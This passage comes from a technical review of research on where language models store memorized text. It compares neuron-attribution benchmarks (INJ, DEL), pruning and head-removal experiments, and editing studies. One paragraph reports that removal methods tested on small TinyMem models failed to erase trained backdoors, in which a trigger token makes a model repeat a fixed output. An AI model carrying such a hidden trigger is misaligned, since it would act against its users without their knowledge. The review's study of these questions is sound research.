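The definition can also misclassify individual texts. A 50% overlap leaves up to half of the continuation unexplained, and the model had to produce every token of it correctly. If a contact form repeats the same labels for each person, the labels would be enough to put it in the guessed category, but the model could not have guessed a phone number. Conversely, a model may be able to guess a standard legal clause that shares few words with its opening.

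A more direct test is to check whether a model that has never seen a text can complete it. Huang and colleagues ran this test on rare sequences using earlier checkpoints of the same model, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran it on a larger scale by retraining models. Both sets of results support the view that extraction counts include text the model did not need to memorize. Both tests rely on outputs, but they require a second model with a different training history.

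The classifiers' trouble with recollection also has more than one explanation. Dentan and colleagues conclude that text seen only a few times is not memorized in a distinct way. But they examined only attention and merged all the heads in a layer, so they could easily have missed a difference in the feed-forward blocks or in a few individual heads. *Don't Forget!* found that other training data affected recited and recollected text differently. The two findings are compatible, since a model could learn two texts under different conditions and still reproduce them with the same attention patterns.

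### Lower layers or upper layers

The studies disagree about which layers matter most. Dentan and colleagues examined which parts of the attention grids contributed most to each classification. The lower layers were most informative for guessed text, with a peak at layer 6 of 36 in the largest model. The upper layers were most informative for recalled text, with a peak at the last layer, where tokens attended mainly to the few tokens just before them. They also cite an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced memorization by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little damage to general performance. Hakimi and colleagues also edit mostly late layers to remove memorized passages.

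Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) made the widest comparison, studying 20 models from six families in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and observed how far the model then departed from the memorized text.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Layers that stood out |
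|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Gradients in the finished model | Lower |
| *Don't Forget!* | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Effects of simulated training updates | Lower |
| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8B to 12B | Differences in attention patterns | Lower for guessed text, upper for recalled text |
| Chen and colleagues | Six families, up to 32B | Effect of replacing single heads | Early to middle, varying by family |

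One possible explanation, proposed by Dentan and colleagues, is that the studies examined different kinds of text. They found that 54% of the memorized examples in the GPT-Neo study were code. Strict syntax makes code easier to guess, so these examples might behave like guessed text and point to the lower layers. This is a reasonable explanation for the GPT-Neo result, but it doesn't work for *Don't Forget!*, which filtered out code and repetitive text and still found that the lower layers were the most sensitive and that most of the learning happened there.

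The models differ too. Chen and colleagues found that important heads were distributed similarly across layers in models of the same family, but differently in other families. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the heads that mattered for several types of text became steadily rarer after the early and middle layers, whereas an OLMo2 model of similar size also had some in later layers. But model family can't explain the sharpest disagreement, because *Don't Forget!* and *Guess or Recall?* both studied Pythia models, two of them the same size.

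The methods probably explain more. Gradients and simulated updates show where a change to the weights would affect a text. A change in a low layer passes through all the layers above it, so it has more chances to alter the output, and comparison with control texts only partly corrects for this. The attention classifiers show where the categories look most different, but the model may not need those layers to reproduce the text. The researchers did not remove anything from the models, and they describe their localization as indirect.

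Upper layers can also seem important because they are close to the output. Chen and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to the running state after every layer to see what the model would have predicted there. For both memorized and other text, the probability of the next token rose slowly at first and then jumped in the later layers, so a late jump is part of how these models produce any text. However, memorized tokens reached much higher probabilities, and reached them well before the final layer.

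These results fit Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that recall has two stages. The lower layers identify the passage, perhaps from a few distinctive words, and the upper layers turn that information into a confident prediction. Lasy and colleagues describe earlier work that similarly concluded that early layers promote the memorized token and later ones increase the model's confidence in it. If the hypothesis is correct, the studies disagree mainly because they observed different stages.

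Two other findings may also be compatible, though they seem to conflict. Stoehr and colleagues replaced a word in the text and found memorized text harder to disrupt than other text. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the running state after the first layer and found memorized text more fragile. Attention patterns largely recovered in later layers, but less so for memorized text. Replacing a word disturbs one position and leaves the other clues intact, while the noise disturbs every position. The studies also measured different effects, output words in the first and attention patterns in the second.

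In the experiments with single heads, the heads that mattered most for one memorized text were usually also important for others of the same type, with an overlap of 68% in the largest Pythia model. Between different types of text, such as code and ordinary prose, the overlap fell to 15%, close to the 11% expected by chance. A few heads were important for nearly every type, and the researchers take these to be crucial for memorization itself. But they replaced heads only while the model was producing memorized text, so those heads could just as well be ones the model needs to write any text.

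Dentan and colleagues propose switching off attention separately for guessed and recalled text. To settle the dispute about layers, such an experiment would have to disable lower and upper layers in the same model and compare the effects on memorized text with those on ordinary text of the same type with the same amount of repetition.

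## Benchmarks that test whether localization methods find the right neurons

Localization studies can disagree about where a model stores a passage partly because nobody knows the right answer. Ordinary training adjusts the weights without recording which adjustments store a particular passage. Researchers could compare a new localization method with an established one, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues call this circular in *LACUNA* (2026), since both methods could be wrong even if they agree. Researchers could also edit the located weights and see whether the output changes, but Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that such edits can succeed even when the information is stored elsewhere.

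Chang and colleagues tried to get around the problem with two benchmarks, which they released in 2023 and published at a computational linguistics conference in 2024. In the INJ benchmark, they planted a new sentence in neurons they chose and checked whether a localization method found those neurons. In the DEL benchmark, they took passages that a model had memorized in pretraining, switched off the neurons a method selected, and checked whether the model lost the target passage but kept the others. They compared five methods, all of which search only the feed-forward blocks.

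### Five ways to score a neuron

Each method gives every neuron an attribution score and selects the *k*% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. The most direct method is Zero-Out, which switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the suffix rises. Scoring all 524,288 neurons in Pythia-6.9B this way took about 8.5 hours for one sequence on one graphics processor. At that rate, 500 sequences would take almost six months, so the researchers did not test Zero-Out on this model.

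Zero-Out can also miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose the correct token scores 2 points below its only rival without neurons A and B, and each neuron adds 5 points to the correct token's score. With both on, the correct token leads by 8 and the loss is 0.0003. Switching off either neuron alone leaves a lead of 3 and a loss of only 0.05. Switching off both puts the rival ahead and raises the loss to 2.13, over 20 times the sum of the two separate effects. Zero-Out would give both neurons low scores even though the model needs at least one of them to favor the correct token.

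The Activations method takes only 0.3 seconds because it needs a single run of the model. It measures how much each neuron adds to the running state, averaged over the *T* tokens of the suffix:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |a_{i,t}|\,\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at position *t*, and $\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$ is the length of its output vector. The idea is that a neuron that adds a lot is probably retrieving something. But the score doesn't depend on the output vector's direction, which determines which words the neuron favors. In the earlier *Pride and Prejudice* example, the neuron with output vector (0, 2) and activation 1.5 scores 3. A neuron with output vector (4, 4) and activation 1 would score 5.7, although it raises "new" and "single" equally and so can't affect the choice between them.

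Integrated Gradients deals with the problem that gradients nearly vanish once a model has memorized a text well. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the current activations, it scales all the activations in a layer up from zero and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial a_i}(\alpha\,\mathbf{a}_t)\,d\alpha$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of the layer's activations at position *t*, and $P_t$ is the probability of the correct token as a function of those activations. Earlier researchers had used this method to look for "knowledge neurons" that hold facts. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps. With 20 steps, one sequence took about 43 minutes on Pythia-6.9B.

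If neurons A and B are in the same layer, Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 0.44, because the two together raise the correct token's probability from 12% to almost 100%. This solves Zero-Out's problem. If they are in different layers, each scores only about 0.05, because the method scales one layer at a time while the other neuron stays on.

The remaining two methods come from network pruning, which shrinks a model by removing unnecessary parts. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. It trains only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep the loss on the memorized sequence low while making the masks small.

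$$\min_{m}\; \ell_m(p,s) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

The penalty λ determines how strongly the method favors a small set of neurons. A neuron's score is its final mask value, which is high if the model can't reproduce the sequence well without that neuron. Slimming scores all the neurons together but takes only about 12 seconds.

Slimming's weakness is that it leaves many masks between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05, one of the best solutions in the example with A and B sets both masks to about 0.66. But a benchmark that switches neurons off leaves each neuron either fully on or fully off, so Slimming solves a slightly different problem from the one the benchmark poses.

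Hard Concrete fixes this by making the masks random during training, in a way that often produces exactly 0 or 1. For each neuron, it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\hat{m}_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log m_i\right)\right), \qquad \bar{m}_i = \min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,\hat{m}_i-0.1)\bigr)$$

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature β controls how strongly the result is pushed toward 0 or 1. The model uses the mask $\bar{m}_i$. For example, if $m_i$ = 1 and β = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.9 turns the neuron fully on and a draw of 0.1 turns it fully off. The penalty is the expected number of neurons whose masks are above zero. Training adjusts $m_i$, and the neuron's final score is $m_i/(1+m_i)$. The method takes about a minute per sequence.

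Both pruning methods look for a small set of neurons that is enough to keep the loss low, but the model may be able to do without that set. In the example, keeping both A and B lowers the loss by only 0.05 compared with keeping one. If the penalty per neuron is higher than that, Hard Concrete does best by keeping only one. Switching off that neuron would then leave the other in place as a backup.

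### INJ: finding neurons chosen in advance

For the INJ benchmark, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had all trained on older text. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model, chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the output vectors across all layers, and trained only those vectors on the sentence. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for each correct token. Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so the researchers knew which neurons had received the new information.

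A localization method then had to find these neurons from the finished model alone. Anyone with the original weights could find them by subtraction, but no such comparison is available for text from a model's original training. The benchmark measures recall, the share of the planted neurons that the method selects:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted neurons selected}}{\text{planted neurons}}$$

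These are the results when the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and the methods selected 0.5%:

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | Not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
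| Activations | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, and the pruning methods clearly did best on the three larger models. Repeating the test on the smallest model with different random neurons, or with 328 sentences instead of 156, barely changed the results.

A method can have high recall even if most of the neurons it selects are wrong. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. About 307 of them are planted, and a method that selects 0.5% of all neurons picks 1,536. With a recall of 68%, Hard Concrete finds about 209 of the planted neurons. The other 1,327 neurons, about 86% of those it selects, are ones the researchers didn't alter.

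Much of this error is unavoidable, because the method has to select five times as many neurons as there are to find. The share of selections that are correct, called precision, follows directly from recall:

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall}\times\frac{\text{share of neurons planted}}{\text{share of neurons selected}}$$

Even with perfect recall, precision could not exceed 20%. A fairer test lets the method select only 0.1% of neurons. Hard Concrete then finds 47.5% of the planted neurons in GPT2-XL, about 146 of 307. Precision is also 47.5% because the selected and planted sets are the same size. A random choice of the same size would typically include none of the planted neurons.

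Requiring methods to select the same share of neurons in every layer also lowers recall somewhat. The researchers planted neurons at random across the whole model, so GPT2-XL has about six per layer on average, but some layers have three and others ten. By a rough calculation, even a perfect ranking within each layer would find only 80% to 85% of them when limited to 0.1% of each layer's neurons.

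Ranking all the neurons in the model together would remove this limit, but it usually made the results worse. When the methods could select 0.5% of neurons from anywhere in the model, recall fell from 29.7% to 6.0% for Integrated Gradients on GPT2-XL, and from 82.3% to 55.8% for Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B. The methods tend to give higher scores to neurons in the lower layers, so a single ranking mostly leaves out the upper ones. Differences in raw scores between layers may therefore mainly reflect how the method scores different layers, which is another reason to be careful with claims about which layers store memorized text.

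### DEL: switching off neurons that hold natural memories

The DEL benchmark uses passages that models memorized in their original training. For each of two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues searched 102,400 training sequences, giving the model 32 tokens and testing it on the next 48, the suffix. They kept passages where the model predicted at least 90% of the suffix tokens correctly and generated text within an edit distance of 20 characters from the true suffix. After removing repetitive text and near-duplicates, they had 505 passages per model.

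OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training data, and a search of public text collections found fewer than ten suitable passages for GPT2-XL. The researchers therefore tried famous and widely copied texts by hand and found 105 the model could reproduce, including poems, speeches, software licenses, web addresses and lists such as the signs of the zodiac.

For each passage, they switched off the neurons a method had selected and measured accuracy, the share of suffix tokens that the model still ranks first when it receives the true preceding tokens. They compared the drop on the target with the average drop on all the other memorized passages. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, to see whether the model's general ability had suffered. On Pythia-6.9B, switching off 0.5% of the neurons had these effects:

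| Method | Drop in accuracy on the target | Drop on other memorized passages | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 points | 11.3 points | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Activations | 26.8 points | 8.1 points | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 |

Accuracy was close to 100% beforehand, so after Hard Concrete the model got about 28 of the target's 48 tokens wrong, compared with about seven in each of the other passages. After Integrated Gradients, it got about 16 wrong in the target and about two in each of the others. Perplexity on ordinary text started at 15.24, so the largest increase was less than 4%.

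This is evidence of localization, because 0.5% of the neurons account for over half of the model's accuracy on the target, while a random set of the same size hardly affects it. But no method erased the target while sparing other passages. Hard Concrete removed the most from the target but also did the most damage to other passages, and Integrated Gradients spared the others but left two-thirds of the target's tokens intact.

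The two methods differ less than the table suggests, because Hard Concrete lowers accuracy more when both switch off the same number of neurons. When it switched off only 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other passages, about the same trade-off as Integrated Gradients achieved with five times as many neurons. On Pythia-2.8B, however, the same comparison favors Integrated Gradients, which lowered accuracy by 30.3 points on the target and 2.1 on the others, against 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete. A fair comparison should therefore match the methods on how much of the target they erase instead of how many neurons they switch off.

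Zero-Out did worse than Hard Concrete on GPT2-XL, even though it scores neurons by switching them off, as the benchmark does. The target lost 46.1 points with Zero-Out and 57.1 with Hard Concrete, while the other passages lost 4.8 points with both methods. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing one neuron doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many. Neurons that back each other up, like A and B in the example, would explain this. The opposite can also happen, because several neurons may each matter a lot on their own but all do the same job, so removing more of them adds little. The pruning methods probably do better because they adjust all the masks at once.

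The pruning methods did best on both benchmarks, but the order of the five methods is only broadly the same, although the researchers describe it as identical, with Activations last. With sentences planted in 0.1% of the neurons, Activations had higher recall than Integrated Gradients on three of the four models, yet it erased less of the target on all three models in the DEL benchmark. The agreement on pruning doesn't show that Hard Concrete finds 82% of the neurons responsible for a natural memory in Pythia-6.9B, because the INJ figure measures recall only for planted sentences.

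### Shared neurons or imprecise methods

For anyone who hopes to delete a single text, the most important result is that switching off its neurons can damage other passages. Chang and colleagues switched off 0.5% of the neurons in GPT2-XL and found that removing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible were also affected by the removal of each other's neurons, and one small set of neurons seemed to be used for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The researchers found web pages that collect quotations from different poems and books, so some of these texts may have appeared together in GPT-2's training data.

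These results have two possible explanations. The model may have neurons that are specific to each passage, but the methods also select broadly useful ones. Or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. The researchers don't determine which explanation is correct. They also point out that whether damage to a related text counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A company deleting one customer's address would want to keep the others, while someone removing a poem might also want to remove other copies or excerpts.

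The extra neurons that Hard Concrete selects must matter to other memorized passages, because random mistakes wouldn't explain the damage. In the INJ benchmark, about half of its selections in GPT2-XL were wrong even when it selected the right number of neurons, but switching off random neurons does almost nothing to memorized text.

Passages closely related to the target can't explain the whole drop either, at least in Pythia-6.9B. The drop averaged 14.7 points across about 500 other passages, and no passage can lose more than 100, so more than 70 must have lost points. If each affected passage lost as much as the target did, the number would be about 125. A typical passage is unlikely to have that many closely related passages in this set, because the researchers had removed near-duplicates.

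The methods may be at fault, because none of them tries to avoid shared neurons. Slimming and Hard Concrete minimize the loss on the target passage, and that objective does not penalize choosing neurons that many other passages also depend on. However, all the methods showed similar patterns of confusion despite working in different ways, which is easier to explain if the passages really do share neurons. A direct test would be to train the masks with an added penalty for selecting neurons that other memorized passages rely on. If erasing the target still damaged the other passages, that would be good evidence for shared neurons.

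*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same unlearning methods (methods for removing knowledge from a trained model). Models with less overlap between their internal representations consistently lost the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest. So at least some collateral damage depends on how a model organizes what it has learned. This is only indirect evidence about the DEL benchmark, and the result may not carry over, because the unlearning methods retrain the weights instead of switching off neurons.

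The benchmarks don't rule out neurons specific to one passage, though later papers sometimes treat the question as settled. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes the benchmarks as a sign that neural functions are intertwined. Boglioni and colleagues cite them as showing that memorized sequences largely share the neurons that attribution methods identify, which is accurate but covers only the neurons those methods select.

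### Spread over the layers

Chang and colleagues also tested whether one layer holds most of a memorized passage. Using scores from Integrated Gradients, they switched off 0.1% of the neurons in every layer of GPT2-XL except the lowest, about 300 in total, and compared this with switching off the same number in a single layer. Switching off neurons across the 47 layers erased much more of the passage. With the three methods that score neurons individually, it erased more than even switching off five times as many neurons in a single layer, or 23.5% of that layer.

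The exception was the bottom of the network, where removing neurons from a single layer greatly damaged both the target and the other passages. The researchers suggest that this part of the model mostly does basic processing that any text needs, so they left the lowest layer intact in the main DEL test. The reported damage to other passages therefore excludes the layer where it would have been worst.

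The comparison is strong evidence against a single storage layer, but it doesn't show that the memory is evenly spread. Choosing 300 neurons from one layer takes the six or so with the highest scores and almost 300 with lower scores, while spreading the choice across 47 layers takes only the top six or so from each. If only a few neurons per layer matter, as the researchers believe, removing the spread-out set will disrupt the memory more even if some layers contribute much more than others. Removing neurons from only one layer also leaves the other layers intact, so they can compensate.

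### Limits of the design

A planted sentence may differ from one memorized in ordinary training. The INJ benchmark changes only the neurons' output vectors, leaving the attention heads and the input weights that determine when a neuron is active unchanged. In ordinary training, all of these can adapt to a passage, and one part of the model might detect the opening while another produces the wording. The benchmark also trains on one sentence alone until the model has memorized it almost perfectly. Boglioni and colleagues criticize this because the training doesn't balance the new sentence against the other text the model has to predict.

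The list of correct neurons may also include some that contribute nothing to the planted sentence, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. An output vector in GPT2-XL consists of 1,600 numbers, so even with 307 vectors, training can adjust almost half a million numbers for a single sentence, and not all of them may be needed. A method that correctly leaves out an unused neuron would lose recall. The researchers reduced this problem by planting sentences in 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%, and recall rose for all the methods.

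Neurons outside the planted set can also help produce the sentence. For example, the definition "Gamma variant, also known as lineage P.1" contains a common phrase, and the model could already predict "as" after "also known". The neurons responsible for that prediction help the model reproduce the sentence, but the benchmark counts them as wrong. INJ measures how well a method finds newly written information, which is a narrower task than finding every neuron that contributes to the output. Some of the 86% of selections counted as errors in GPT2-XL may therefore be neurons that the model uses to produce the sentence.

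Both benchmarks ignore attention. Chang and colleagues followed earlier work that treats feed-forward blocks as the model's memory, but more recent studies suggest that attention is also important. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reduced verbatim reproduction by removing only attention heads. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, the weights whose removal stopped extraction were mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers. Dentan and colleagues examined only attention, arguing that it links the prefix to the suffix.

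Like any ablation, the DEL benchmark can show that the model needs certain neurons to produce a text, but not that those neurons store it. Comparing the target with other passages helps rule out neurons the model uses for all kinds of text, since removing those should damage every passage about equally. The comparison can't rule out a neuron that responds only to a rare combination of names in the target's opening, because removing it would also hurt the target far more than other passages.

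Setting an activation to zero can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so part of the damage may come from the disturbance itself. The researchers mention alternatives, such as replacing an activation with its average value, but did not try them. Because the model receives the true preceding tokens, the accuracy scores measure partial damage well but are a poor guide to whether someone could still extract the text.

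Finally, any result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tracked which components the models relied on for various tasks. The important components shifted during training, even for a task the model already did well, and attention changed much more than the feed-forward blocks. The tasks included arithmetic and judging sentiment but not reciting memorized text. If memorized passages behave similarly, a list of neurons could become outdated after fine-tuning, although a list of feed-forward neurons might stay accurate longer than a list of attention heads.

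### Later tests of the same methods

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, tested the five methods again with a more practical goal. They wanted to remove a whole set of memorized sequences at once while keeping the model's general performance. For each method, they tried several settings and reported the best compromise. Three of the methods were fast enough to run on the Pythia models, where the researchers used the passages that Chang and colleagues had collected. They also introduced methods that remove individual weights instead of whole neurons, including one called BalancedSubnet. These are some of their results for Pythia-6.9B:

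| Method | Passages still memorized | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activations | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 |

The methods rank very differently here than in the original benchmarks. Activations removed more memorized text than Hard Concrete and raised perplexity less, while Slimming removed the least. On Pythia-2.8B, Activations and Hard Concrete left about the same share of passages intact, but Activations again raised perplexity less. Both sets of results can hold, because finding neurons shared by many memorized passages is a different task from finding those that matter most for one. The new ranking fits the idea of shared neurons, since a crude measure of activity may be enough to find parts of the network that are active whenever the model recites.

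BalancedSubnet learns which weights to remove by trying to disrupt the memorized sequences while penalizing the removal of weights the model needs for ordinary text. Its good result suggests that some of the damage in earlier experiments occurred because the methods had no such penalty. But the penalty protected only ordinary text, so the result doesn't show whether a method could remove one memorized passage and spare the others. Sakarvadia and colleagues also conclude that removing weights generally works better than removing neurons. Their figures for Pythia-6.9B support this only in part, because the other weight-based methods left the model with perplexities between 29 and 39, higher than with any of the three neuron-based methods.

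They also tested all five neuron methods on TinyMem, a collection of very small models that they trained on text or number sequences with unusual passages inserted. In a four-layer language model, every method eliminated memorized passages in which they had randomly altered some tokens. Zero-Out barely raised perplexity, from 56.9 to 57.3, while Hard Concrete raised it to 69.9. None of the five worked on backdoors, where a trigger token makes the model repeat one fixed token, and the model still produced the trained response 100% of the time.

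*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports the same pattern on TinyMem. However, a backdoor is closer to a rule than to a memorized passage, because the same response follows the trigger in many contexts. The failure on backdoors shows that the methods don't find every kind of learned behavior, but it is weaker evidence about how well they locate an ordinary passage.

*LACUNA* comes closest to a successor to the INJ benchmark. Boglioni and colleagues built models in which they knew where certain information was stored. They made up 1,200 people with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, divided them into six groups, and assigned each group a random 5% of the trainable weights. Training text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all the trainable weights. This let the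 model learn the personal details alongside everything else, in attention layers as well as feed-forward blocks.

The researchers then used three existing unlearning methods to make models with 1 and 7 billion parameters forget half of the selected people, and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though it had largely stopped the model from outputting the addresses. A method given the location in advance scored 0.915.

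This shows that a model's output can change as intended even when the changes to its weights are almost unrelated to where the information is stored. The researchers didn't test any of the five methods in the earlier benchmarks, so the result isn't direct evidence about them. The AUC measures where an unlearning method made its changes, so a method could identify the right weights and still score poorly if it also changed others.

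*LACUNA* also suggests that memorized information may need a larger share of the weights than the INJ benchmark implies. When the researchers allowed each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model learned the personal details well enough to be useful, whereas Chang and colleagues planted sentences in the output vectors of just 0.1% of the neurons. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each group in *LACUNA* had to hold information about 200 people, while the INJ benchmark planted only one sentence at a time. The weights in *LACUNA* also had to keep working for ordinary text, and training on that text kept changing them.

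## Removing or editing parts of a trained model

Researchers often test where an ordinary pretrained model stores a passage by changing a suspected part and checking whether the model stops producing the text. Even if it stops, the text may have been stored elsewhere. In *LACUNA*, unlearning methods changed a model's answers while mostly altering the wrong weights. Experiments on facts also show that an edit to a fact can succeed in almost any layer.

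### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact with Causal Tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. For example, the model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. The researchers then copied the feed-forward outputs of a few neighboring layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

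$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 46.2%, the effect would be 0.5, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the information.

Next, they edited each fact with ROME, a method that rewrites the output weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. If Causal Tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

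ROME's edits usually succeeded, even in many layers where tracing had found little. Average success was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. In layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The high success rate is the more important result. The weak correlation is less striking than it looks, because success was so close to 100% in almost every layer that there was little variation for tracing to explain.

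Erasing a fact is more like suppressing a memorized passage than replacing the fact is, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by minimizing the probability of the true answer. Across all their editing tasks and methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because every layer adds to the same running state. For example, if the middle layers put "Seattle" 8 points ahead of "Rome", editing a later layer to add 10 points to "Rome" changes the answer without changing what the middle layers contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to. They still think Causal Tracing may correctly show where the model carries a fact, even if an edit works best at a different layer.

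The inference is probably even weaker for a memorized passage. Replacing a fact requires making the model produce one particular wrong answer, but almost any wrong token can interrupt a passage, and the model may then continue with different text.

### Deleting leaves less freedom than rewriting

One reply is that these edits have too much freedom. ROME can write new information into a matrix with millions of weights, so it's no surprise that edits in many different places can each change an answer. A tightly restricted edit might be better evidence of where the answer is stored.

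Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness instead of a stored text. Earlier researchers had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing those whose outputs best let simple classifiers tell true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random sets often did as well as the selected one. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model, even though truthfulness can't be stored exclusively in each of five different heads.

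Ablation is more restrictive than editing because it can only remove a component's contribution, not add a new one. But if ablating a component stops the model from reproducing a passage, this shows only that the model needed the component to reproduce it, not that the component stored the text. The single-head ablation in Pythia illustrates this.

Searching over millions of possible deletions is a kind of training, so it gives ablation some freedom to create new behavior in a model. Earlier work found functional networks inside random, untrained ones just by choosing which weights to remove, and one of the methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested builds on that work. If the search's objective includes disrupting particular passages, the search may disrupt them by deleting weights that don't store them. Deletions chosen without reference to any memorized text avoid this problem.

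### Removing heads chosen for another purpose

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* comes close to this ideal. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads a model could do without on ordinary text. They gave each head *h* a gate that was either open or closed, left all the weights unchanged, and trained the gates to minimize

$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

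Here *L* is the loss on ordinary text, and a gate is open when $\sigma(\alpha_h)$, a number between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. The researchers set *r* to 1, so the left-hand term is zero as long as the reduced model predicts the text at least as well as the original. The other term rewards closing gates, and neither term depends on memorized sequences.

They then counted how many memorized sequences the models still reproduced exactly under greedy decoding, given 32 tokens and tested on the next 32. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random. These are the results when they trained the gates on Wikipedia articles:

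| Model | Heads removed | Sequences reproduced: before | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed | Perplexity: before | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

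In GPT2-XL, removing the chosen heads cut the number of reproduced sequences by 91.5% and improved perplexity. Random removal suppressed slightly more text but ruined the model, and a model that can't predict ordinary text can't be expected to reproduce memorized text. A count of reproduced sequences is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of what else the model lost.

The perplexity figures measure only part of that loss. The researchers trained the gates on the same kind of text they used to measure perplexity, so the improvement may reflect a better fit to Wikipedia. The memorized sequences came from broader collections of web pages, books and code. As in the Pythia ablations, the exact-match test makes the reduction look larger. A model that chose the right token 92.6% of the time, independently at each position, would produce the GPT2-XL result.

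In a second experiment, the researchers trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This selected different heads, 558 in GPT2-XL, and with these removed the model could still reproduce 1,133 sequences. The researchers conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads.

This may well be right, but the sets are too large to establish it. Two sets of 729 and 558 heads must share at least 87 of the model's 1,200, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 339. A small group of crucial heads could easily be in both. The random removals don't establish it either, because they damaged the model badly. The random-removal counts for GPT2-XL are also identical in the two experiments, even though one removed 171 more heads, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake. A better test would remove two sets with no heads in common and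 check that the model still handles a wide range of ordinary text.

### Attention that settles on one token

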